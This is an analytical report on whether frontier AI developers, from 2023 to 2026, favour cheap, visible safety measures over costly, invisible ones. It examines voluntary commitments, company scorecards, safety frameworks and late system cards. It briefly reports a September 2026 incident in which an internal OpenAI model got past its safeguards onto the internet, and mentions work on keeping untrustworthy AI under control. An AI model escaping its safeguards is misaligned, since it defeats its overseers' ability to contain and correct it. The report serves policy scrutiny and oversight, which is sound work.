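# Do frontier AI developers adopt cheap, visible safety measures and delay costly, invisible ones? The record from 2023 to 2026

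## The claim and what it means by cheap, costly, visible and invisible

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. In 2026 that mainly means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but the group has no exact boundary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of safety grades, also covers the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. A safety measure is anything a frontier developer does to lower the risk of serious harm from its models, from publishing a document to halting a training run. Critics often charge that developers readily adopt measures that are cheap and visible to outsiders, and delay those that are expensive or impossible for outsiders to check.

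### What the companies promised

The main record of promises starts on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to find dangerous behaviour, including risks related to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and a model's capacity to copy itself. They agreed to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which are all someone needs to copy it), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to develop tools that tell users when sound or images come from AI,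 publish a report with every significant new model, research societal risks such as bias, and work on AI for problems like cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are far easier to check than others. The public reports are supposed to cover the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. Anyone can look for a report and check it against that list. To protect model weights, companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it and to run an insider-threat programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property". That standard depends on each company's own practice, which outsiders do not know.

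The model-specific items applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they required no changes to existing products. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* also points out that the companies had not agreed how red-teaming results should affect release decisions or when a company could publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and that their labelling promise did not cover AI-written text.

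In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations, including all five leading developers, signed a second set of commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) repeated the practices of 2023 and added that each signatory would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which model capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards they would require. The Seoul text also contains the most costly promise in either document, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the framework's thresholds.

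The companies kept much of the control over what that promise would require of them. They set the thresholds themselves, with outside input "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed one. They may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, dates the first frameworks to September 2023, before Seoul. Its 2025 edition lists twelve companies with a framework.

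Laws and incidents followed in 2025 and 2026. California and New York passed acts that require developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the EU drew up a code with similar duties for its signatories. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model got past its safeguards and onto the internet. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models.

### Who makes the charge

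Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they turn out to be untrustworthy, has made the point about cost most bluntly. He thinks AI safety researchers focus far too much on scenarios in which companies are willing to adopt seriously costly and inconvenient measures. He attributes this to reticence both inside and outside the companies. Staff who accurately described how little delay their employer would tolerate would make the employer sound reckless. Worried outsiders dislike discussing a future with only cheap measures, partly because they fear making it seem acceptable and partly because they hope that asking for a lot will win at least a small concession. This is a judgement about how companies will behave, and testing it requires a record of cases.

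The clearest statement of the claim about visibility concerns the theft of models. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the safety practices of AI companies, argues that security good enough to stop the most capable states would slow a developer down and put it behind its rivals, so companies are not planning for it. The site also argues that a developer cannot demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to. Each company therefore has reason to suspect that others are neglecting security, and gains little credit for maintaining its own.

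Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on the files of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Using cases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, she reports that companies seem not to keep their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. She recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Her cases show that companies break commitments under pressure, but they don't show how often companies keep them, because the Midas Project looks for breaches.

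Shlegeris has since qualified the emphasis on cost. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, he still treats a measure's cost to the developer as an important predictor of whether a company will adopt it, but thinks it may not be most of the explanation. Other factors may matter more, such as how easy the request is to understand, which groups like it, and whether anyone can verify it. A company under pressure from people who cannot judge safety well will do whatever satisfies them at the least cost to itself, and some of that will be for show. He also says he now leans more towards pushing companies into bigger sacrifices than he did before. If he is right, a measure's cost and its visibility separately affect whether companies adopt it, so they need separate definitions.

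### Cost

Whether a safety measure is cheap depends on how much it demands of other employees as well as how much computing power it uses. *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 essay by Shlegeris, imagines ten employees who worry about AI systems turning against their makers, at a company that mostly does not. They might get 3% of the company's computing power. Their measures would also have to require almost nothing of their colleagues, who would undo anything that made their own work harder. A commenter with experience of Google's systems objected that almost no useful measure leaves everyone's work unaffected, and thought the ten would probably get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. The commenter's one near-exception was monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact.

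In this report, a measure is costly if it significantly hurts a developer in at least one of four ways. It can take a lot of money, computing power or staff time. It can delay a release, as weeks of extra testing do. It can slow research, as when engineers can work with a model only inside a locked-down facility. Or it can drive customers away, as when a filter refuses legitimate requests. Hardly any measure is free, so a measure counts as cheap if it does none of these to a significant degree.

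Redwood Research offers a common unit for most of these costs. It compares the developer's speed of progress towards its goals with its speed if it ignored the danger altogether. A safety measure might then cost as much as slowing everything the company does by 20%. This unit is good, but outsiders rarely have the figures to apply it, so they have to reason from the kind of cost involved.

The cost of a safety measure also depends on whether rivals adopt it. Strict security that would cripple a company acting alone would set it back much less if its rivals accepted the same burden. OpenAI said that its September 2026 pause came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and it has called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. Cost also depends on a company's size. When Anthropic's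 chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory audits and risk assessments in November 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks replied that big laboratories can absorb these fixed costs and small ones cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Some measures recover part of their cost by improving the product, such as a filter that stops users from tricking a model into misbehaviour.

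We have to estimate a measure's cost from what it requires of a developer, before we look at who adopted it. If we call a measure costly because companies have delayed it, the claim that they delay costly measures becomes true by definition.

### Visibility

A measure is visible if an outsider can tell from public evidence whether it is in place, and invisible if the outsider has only the developer's word. The default audience is the public, but others see more or different things. Customers notice refusals and late products. Governments can see things that the public cannot. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may withhold information from the public if publishing it would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but it should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government. Rivals often see no more than the public does, as AI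 Lab Watch points out about security.

Whether developers have kept a safety commitment can be visible to a government body but not to the public. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to allow testing of their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The institute knew throughout whether it had access, but the public found out from journalists about half a year after the promise.

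Even employees may not know what security protections their company has. One former OpenAI employee, in the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, wished that the company would adopt better security but had not left for that reason. This person wrote that if they had left over security, they would first have tried harder to find out what protections OpenAI had.

Companies do describe their invisible measures, but describing a measure doesn't make the measure itself visible. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, as reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Readers of the essay cannot inspect the clusters or tell whether 18,000 is most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had or a small part of them.

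Such statements are still some evidence, because false ones are risky. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the 2023 commitments had no enforcement mechanism, but that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could pursue a company that broke a public promise for deceiving the public. This is a reason to believe a company's specific factual claims somewhat more than its general assurances, but it does not make the underlying measure visible.

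### From promise to practice

People often disagree about the record because they count different things as adoption. A developer can promise a measure, publish the rules for it, put it into practice, keep it in practice, and let someone else verify this. At each step, some developers have not gone on to the next.

xAI promised a safety framework in Seoul. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months late. The fuller version ruled out the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the ground that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. Anthropic, for its part, had written into its framework a pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and took the pledge out in February 2026.

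A developer may do everything right and still leave outsiders unable to verify it. When Google upgraded a reasoning mode of its Gemini model in February 2026, the Midas Project asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first referred to the evaluations of the earlier model, then said that Google had carried out further ones and that these confirmed the launch was safe. That may be true, but outsiders had only the spokesperson's statement to go on. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed at the White House to measures that include independent audits, though Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

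Adopting a measure means putting it into practice and keeping it in place. Promises and announcements do not count. Publishing a safety framework or a system card (the report on a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) does count, because publication is itself the measure. Following the framework is a separate measure, and often a much more costly one.

### Telling cost and visibility apart

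With these definitions, one can sort measures into four groups.

| | Visible from outside | Invisible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap** | Publishing a safety framework; publishing a system card | Reviewing staff use of internal models after the fact; a rule that senior managers must see red-teaming results before a release |
| **Costly** | Withholding a finished model from customers who expect it; a misuse classifier (a filter that blocks dangerous requests) that also turns away some honest users | Security strong enough to stop the most capable states; a large share of computing power reserved for safety research |

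These placements are rough, and a measure can move between categories. In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is costly, but outsiders cannot directly observe it. They may later be able to infer it from release dates, though only loosely, because, as Amodei acknowledged, smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time.

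Most measures are either cheap and visible or costly and invisible. Documents are cheap to produce and meant for others to read, while the expensive work tends to involve data centres, research teams and budgets that outsiders can't inspect. A critic may observe that every leading developer has published a framework and that none has shown it could keep out a determined state. This could be because developers avoid cost or because they neglect whatever earns no credit. The observation fits both explanations equally well, and adding similar examples wouldn't show which is correct.

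Measures that are cheap but invisible, such as reviewing internal logs, and those that are costly but visible, such as holding back a model, can show whether cost or visibility drives developers. If cost drives them, they will review the logs but resist holding back the model, and if visibility drives them, they will do the opposite. If both matter, developers should neglect some measures of each kind, and the record should show which consideration usually prevails.

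The evidence on cheap but invisible measures is unavoidably the weakest. It comes from incidents, leaks, former staff and the occasional outside evaluator, which tend to reveal failures, and from companies' own announcements, which tend to omit them.

### The four parts of the charge

Stated so that evidence could refute it, the charge consists of four claims.

1. Developers reliably adopt measures that are cheap and visible. Missing system cards, missed deadlines for frameworks and labels that companies announce but do not apply would all count against this, especially if they are common among the leading developers. xAI's six-month delay is one such case.
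2. Developers delay costly measures even when outsiders can see them. The evidence against would be a developer that gave up revenue, customers or time in plain view before a law or an accident forced it to. A pause that follows an incident is weaker evidence, since by then the cost of carrying on has risen too.
3. Developers delay invisible measures even when these are cheap. Here one would look for auditors, insiders or incident reports showing that simple internal safeguards were already in place before anybody outside asked about them.
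4. The reason for the delays is incentives and not technical difficulty. Delays that persist after a developer has committed serious resources, or after the incentives have turned in favour of the measure, would point the other way.

The claim about incentives is the hardest to test, because outsiders cannot easily tell difficulty from unwillingness. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether companies left text out of their 2023 labelling promise because of the known technical obstacles or for political reasons. Security against states is even harder to judge. AI Lab Watch's impression from talking to security specialists is that even a company willing to pay for it would struggle to build it in less than a couple of years. A developer that lacks it in 2026 may therefore face a real technical obstacle only because it chose not to start in 2024.

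The most useful comparisons keep the technology the same while the incentive changes, such as when a new law or a large customer demands a measure that companies had long called impractical. If companies then adopt it within weeks, difficulty was not the obstacle. Testimony is less useful. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies, which implies that incentives are the problem. Sacks called the same proposals regulatory capture, an attempt by large companies to burden small ones. Amodei may well be right, but as a chief executive he has an interest in the answer, because a company that blames competition for its delays looks better than one that does not know how to make its models safe.

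## What company scorecards show and what they cannot

Several research groups have tried to measure how often companies keep their promises by scoring many companies on the same questions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments: the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023 (among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir), and Apple, which signed in July 2024. xAI is not a signatory, so the study covers only four of the five leading developers.

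### Scoring the White House commitments

The commitments do not specify what counts as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each of the eight commitments, and took the wording from the original. For instance, the commitment on model weights became three indicators, covering a secure working environment, insider threats and limits on access. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator described. It earned no point if the documents were too vague or the researchers found none.

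The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company then controls its own score. Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team calls this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so individual scores deserve some caution. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

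On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

The table gives the results most relevant to cost and visibility. The figures for the four leading developers are averages of the company scores that Wang and colleagues published.

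| Measure | All 16 companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Labels for AI-made sound and images | 92.2% | 100% | Yes |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 82% | Yes |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 83% | Only through company reports |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% | 75% | Yes |
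| Protecting model weights | 17% | 42% | No |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | 2 of 4 | The agreement, but not what passes under it |

The scoring rules exaggerate the gap between the average scores for labels (92%) and security (17%), a gap that appears to support the charge that developers favor cheap, visible measures. Half of the companies, including Anthropic, made no audio or image models and received full marks for labels by default. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a technical standard for recording where content came from. Apple, one of the other two, scored zero.

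Companies that barely develop models got no such allowance on security, although Wang and colleagues concede that a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for them. The one exception is Palantir, which explains why the paper gives two averages for security, 17% in the published abstract and 22.9% in the results section. In the higher figure, Palantir gets all three security points because it does not develop frontier models. Elsewhere the paper lists it among the 11 companies with no points. If Palantir has none, no company earned all three points, and the 16 companies together earned 8 of a possible 48, which is 17%.

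The scores on information sharing fit the charge better, because they cover both easy and demanding ways of keeping the same promise. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven belonged to a forum that, as far as the researchers could tell, passes on information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models. Joining a consortium takes almost no effort, whereas giving a government access to a model takes staff time and may reveal problems that the company then has to deal with.

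### Cheap and visible measures that companies skipped

The charge fits the scores for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, least well. A bounty is cheap for a company of this size, and most bounties work only if outsiders know about them. Yet eight of the 16 companies earned no points here. This surprised Wang and colleagues, since a company has every reason to publicise a bounty. They connect the result with earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that company policies on outside testing were unclear and could leave researchers afraid of legal action. Companies may also dislike inviting strangers to find embarrassing faults, a drawback that measures of money and staff time miss.

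The average score for bounty programmes understates how well frontier developers did. Companies such as Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored zero, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned both available points. Google and Meta earned one each because they added AI systems to their existing bounty programmes but did not set up new ones.

The leading developers did skip other cheap, visible measures. OpenAI, despite ranking first, lost points because its documents did not describe its main model's limitations comprehensively or say which uses were appropriate, although a few more pages would have fixed both. Google and Meta earned no credit for reporting the results of adversarial tests, although both had carried out red-teaming. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, but the marking here was strict. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million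 fund for AI education, which the researchers did not count because its description covered what AI can do but not its nature, limitations or impact.

So the leading developers adopted most of the cheap, visible measures, and did so more often than the other signatories, but even in 2024 they did not reliably adopt every one.

### Two broader scorecards

The evidence in that study is now about two years old. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has more recent evidence in its Summer 2026 index, which covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, safety benchmarks and journalism, and sent every company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best.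 They could decide how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The Institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C | C+ | D |
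| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F | F |

The Institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its table. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the usual 2.3 for a C+.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which is the pattern we would expect if the charge were true. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, as well as the monitoring of models inside the company. However, a low grade there does not necessarily mean that a company avoided the expense. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and a company could spend heavily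 on a problem nobody knows how to solve and still earn that verdict. Meta fits the pattern less well, since it did slightly better on its safety framework than on information sharing.

The Institute found that most companies had skipped another cheap and visible measure. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, which tells staff how to report dangers and how the company will protect them if they do. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related material.

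Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from a different finding, that leading developers had weakened earlier commitments, including their pledges to pause. The evidence for this is unusually good because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, measures only how much companies disclose about the data and computing power used to build a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that for the first edition, in October 2023, researchers scored ten companies on 100 indicators from public information and let the companies contest the results. For the second, in May 2024, they instead asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. The average score rose from 37 to 58 between these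 editions and then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. In 2025, companies disclosed least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

AI companies probably became less transparent in 2025, as Stanford HAI concludes, but the first two averages come from different groups of companies and different ways of gathering evidence, so the rise before the fall may partly reflect a change of method. Either way, the record does not fit the idea that companies reliably do whatever is cheap and visible. Disclosing facts about a model takes little staff time compared with building it, yet the average company earned well under half the points. Some of these disclosures are still expensive, though, because details of training data can help rivals and invite lawsuits.

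### Why a low score need not mean a missing safeguard

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. This is a serious problem for the two that are meant to assess what companies do, though not for the transparency index, which is meant to record what companies fail to disclose. A safeguard that nobody has described counts as missing, so invisible measures score badly even if the company has adopted them.

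Wang and colleagues point out that companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so they may be keeping the others without leaving public evidence. They add that too much openness about security could weaken it. The Future of Life Institute writes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, and that it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose the amount.

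Two companies could protect their weights equally well and still get very different scores on the three indicators in the White House study. Suppose both work in a secure environment, watch for insider threats and limit access, but only one describes this on its website. That company would score 100%, while the other, which keeps quiet to avoid helping attackers, would score zero. Their average would be 50%, even though both have all three safeguards in place. A third company that only limited access, and said so, would score 33%, which is higher than the silent company's score.

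If companies tell the truth, the score for a measure is the share of companies that have it multiplied by the share of those that disclose it. With a security score of 17%, the share of safeguards in place could be anywhere from 17%, if companies disclosed all of them, to 100%, if they disclosed one in six. For bug bounties, the disclosure rate is close to 100% because hidden bounties attract few reports, so the score of 34% is probably close to the actual adoption rate.

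If a company doesn't mention a safety measure, that is still some evidence that it lacks the measure, but how strong depends on how often companies that have the measure disclose it. Suppose half of all companies have a programme against insider threats, and one in five of those say so publicly. If a company has said nothing, the chance that it has a programme falls only from 50% to 44%. Now suppose half of all companies run a bug bounty, and 95% of those announce it. If a company has said nothing, the chance that it runs one falls from 50% to about 5%.

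Some companies received zeros in the White House study despite having taken relevant steps. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point for them because it did not show that they covered the kinds of risk named in the commitment. Anthropic described tools for managing access in its safety framework but earned no point for restricting access to model weights because it did not specifically say that the tools applied to the weights. In both cases the researchers followed their rules, but the scores may understate what the companies were doing.

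Wang and colleagues partly answer this by noting that at least one company earned each of the three security points. It must therefore be possible to reveal this much without obvious harm, and the others could do the same. A company with good security should also want credit for it, which makes silence a little suspicious. But this assumes that outsiders will believe the claim, and AI Lab Watch argued that companies gain little credit because they cannot prove it. The 2024 edition of the transparency index also gives a reason to read less into silence. When its researchers asked companies for reports, the companies disclosed new information within months, so at least some of their earlier silence had covered things they knew and could have revealed.

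The low security score therefore cannot show that companies neglect invisible measures, because companies that had decent security but seldom talked about it would score about as low. It does show that the public had very little evidence of good security at the end of 2024, nearly a year and a half after the first companies promised it.

### Evidence that does not depend on disclosure

Outsiders can sometimes learn about invisible measures from an auditor working inside a company, who may find safeguards that the company never announced or discover that an announced one is missing. But audits tend to make the industry look better than it is. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides what to show, and companies that allow audits are probably better run than those that refuse. There is also little of this evidence so far. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that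 almost none of the nine companies had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations.

Incident investigations have the opposite bias. They show how safeguards held up under real strain, but only at companies where something went wrong and somebody noticed. A company that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a long list can be a good sign. Counts of public incidents also mislead. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but Stanford HAI warns that it over-represents English-language media and prominent cases.

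Courts can force companies to hand over internal documents, and witnesses who lie under oath risk punishment. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and a settlement can end the case before the documents become public. Lawsuits also come only after harm has occurred. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, in a case the Institute lists among those over self-harm and wrongful death. Such a case could reveal a good deal about how the company protects its users, but nobody has a reason to sue over poorly protected model weights until someone steals them.

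Leaks and former employees can expose practices that no company would volunteer. But people seldom leak that a safeguard is working, and many stay quiet out of fear. The Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the signer from criticising the company. Where staff face such agreements, an absence of complaints is poor evidence that the company's practices are sound.

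A confidential survey would let companies describe their security without informing attackers, but the Institute published the answers to its survey in full. Other researchers have also asked companies for statements on the record. In December 2024, for example, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon to ask about its progress on the White House commitments before publishing a review of them. Whether confidential or public, surveys depend on companies to describe themselves, and companies can judge themselves generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only information that was not public.

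Companies can also decline to answer. The four that did not answer the Institute's survey in 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received the four lowest overall scores. Weak companies may avoid surveys, or the missing answers may have pulled their scores down, since taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud, so answering did not guarantee a much better score.

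Because these biases favor different conclusions, the most convincing evidence about an invisible measure comes from someone with a reason to report the opposite. An auditor paid by the company is more credible when reporting a serious gap than when reporting none, and a critical former employee is more credible when admitting that a safeguard worked.

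## Published policies, system cards and content labels

Most of these biases don't affect published documents. Publishing such documents is also cheap and visible, so if developers reliably adopt any kind of safety measure, it should be this one.

### Who published a safety framework

Three of the five leading developers had a framework before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. The companies that signed in Seoul had until 10 February 2025, when the next summit opened in Paris, to publish one. Naver of South Korea did so in 2024. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline, and Amazon, Microsoft, the Canadian company Cohere and G42 of Abu Dhabi published theirs within days of Meta. xAI had only a draft by the deadline.

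Nine of the sixteen original signatories had a finished framework by the deadline, and a tenth had a draft. The other six were Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

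As far as the public record shows, none of the six has published a framework since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, still included none from them in its December 2025 version. The Future of Life Institute's evidence, which runs to June 2026, confirms this for Mistral and Z.ai. Four more companies have signed since Seoul. Of these, Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, Nvidia by March 2025 according to METR (2025), while Minimax and 01.AI have not. In total, twelve of the twenty signatories have published one.

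A company without a public framework may still have a private one. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which it must give the EU's AI Office a framework but need not always publish it in full. The companies that made the Seoul promise, however, agreed to publish their frameworks.

The Midas Project counted fewer successes at the deadline because it judged what the documents contained. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), a survey by the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the project found six signatories had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The project's own announcement (The Midas Project, 2025) listed Meta, which had published on time, among the companies that had not fully met the commitments. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, so a company could apparently meet all the commitments and still produce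 a mediocre framework.

### What the frameworks leave open

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks' content. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

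These scores are low, but the standard is very high. Aviation has had decades to develop its practices, and nobody yet knows how to do some of what the criteria require. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have written much stronger frameworks by copying what others already did.

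The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The imaginary company would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks were unclear about who had the final decision or could veto a release. Writing this down takes little time, and there are many examples to copy from other industries. Neither technical difficulty nor the expense of writing therefore explains the omission, but a named person with a veto could later delay a product.

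All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Microsoft defended using qualitative rather than numerical thresholds in its framework, correctly noting that the science of assessing these risks is young and still changing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded a different reason at Anthropic, which wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and shared its current list of worrying weapons-related abilities only with selected bodies, such as the government's AI Safety Institute. A detailed public list might help people who want to build such weapons.

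xAI and Magic relied much more on numbers. Because xAI had put a number on its limit for lying, outsiders could see that its coding model exceeded it. A vague threshold would have spared xAI that embarrassment. Numbers are cheap to publish, then, but they make later breaches visible, and a company that expects to need some room for manoeuvre has a reason to leave them out.

METR compared what the twelve companies' published policies included as of December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Among the five leading developers, only xAI had no condition for halting development. Promises to halt, the costliest to keep, were somewhat rarer than the others, but most companies included them.

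AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes clauses in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also reserved the right to do less if their competitors did less. OpenAI's clause was the strictest. The company could lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and only if lowering them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

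The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers had fuller frameworks in 2026, but that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risks of new models. The Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

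### Late and missing system cards

A system card, unlike a safety framework, is naturally due when the model comes out, because that is when readers need it. Developers that signed the 2023 commitments promised to publish a report for every significant new model. In 2025, three of the leading developers released prominent models without one.

| Model | Released | Card published | Lag | Company's explanation |
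|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Safety testing took place before launch |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | Not a frontier model |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None at launch |

OpenAI first offered deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan, and published the system card 23 days later. In the card, the company wrote that it had carried out safety tests and internal reviews before the launch. If so, it already had most of the card's contents and was late only in publishing them. Customers had been using the product for three weeks when OpenAI reported in the card, as METR notes, that without safeguards its models were "on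 the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats.

Google told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it had not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. It said it had already tested the model for safety. The experimental label was a weak reason for the delay, because Google had opened the model to all users of its free app within days. TechCrunch also noted that Google had published no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it contained too little information to judge the model's risks.

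OpenAI gave a more principled reason for not publishing a separate system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was less capable overall than OpenAI's best reasoning models, and the 2023 commitments covered only significant releases. But OpenAI alone decided what counted as frontier, and it was promoting GPT-4.1 as a major improvement for programmers. A month later, when the model reached ChatGPT, OpenAI opened a web page with safety-test results for its models. The page gave the public much less information than a card would have.

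xAI took longest. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and, as AI Lab Watch reports, announced in August that the model might have dangerous biological and chemical abilities and needed safeguards. By then the public had been using it for six weeks.

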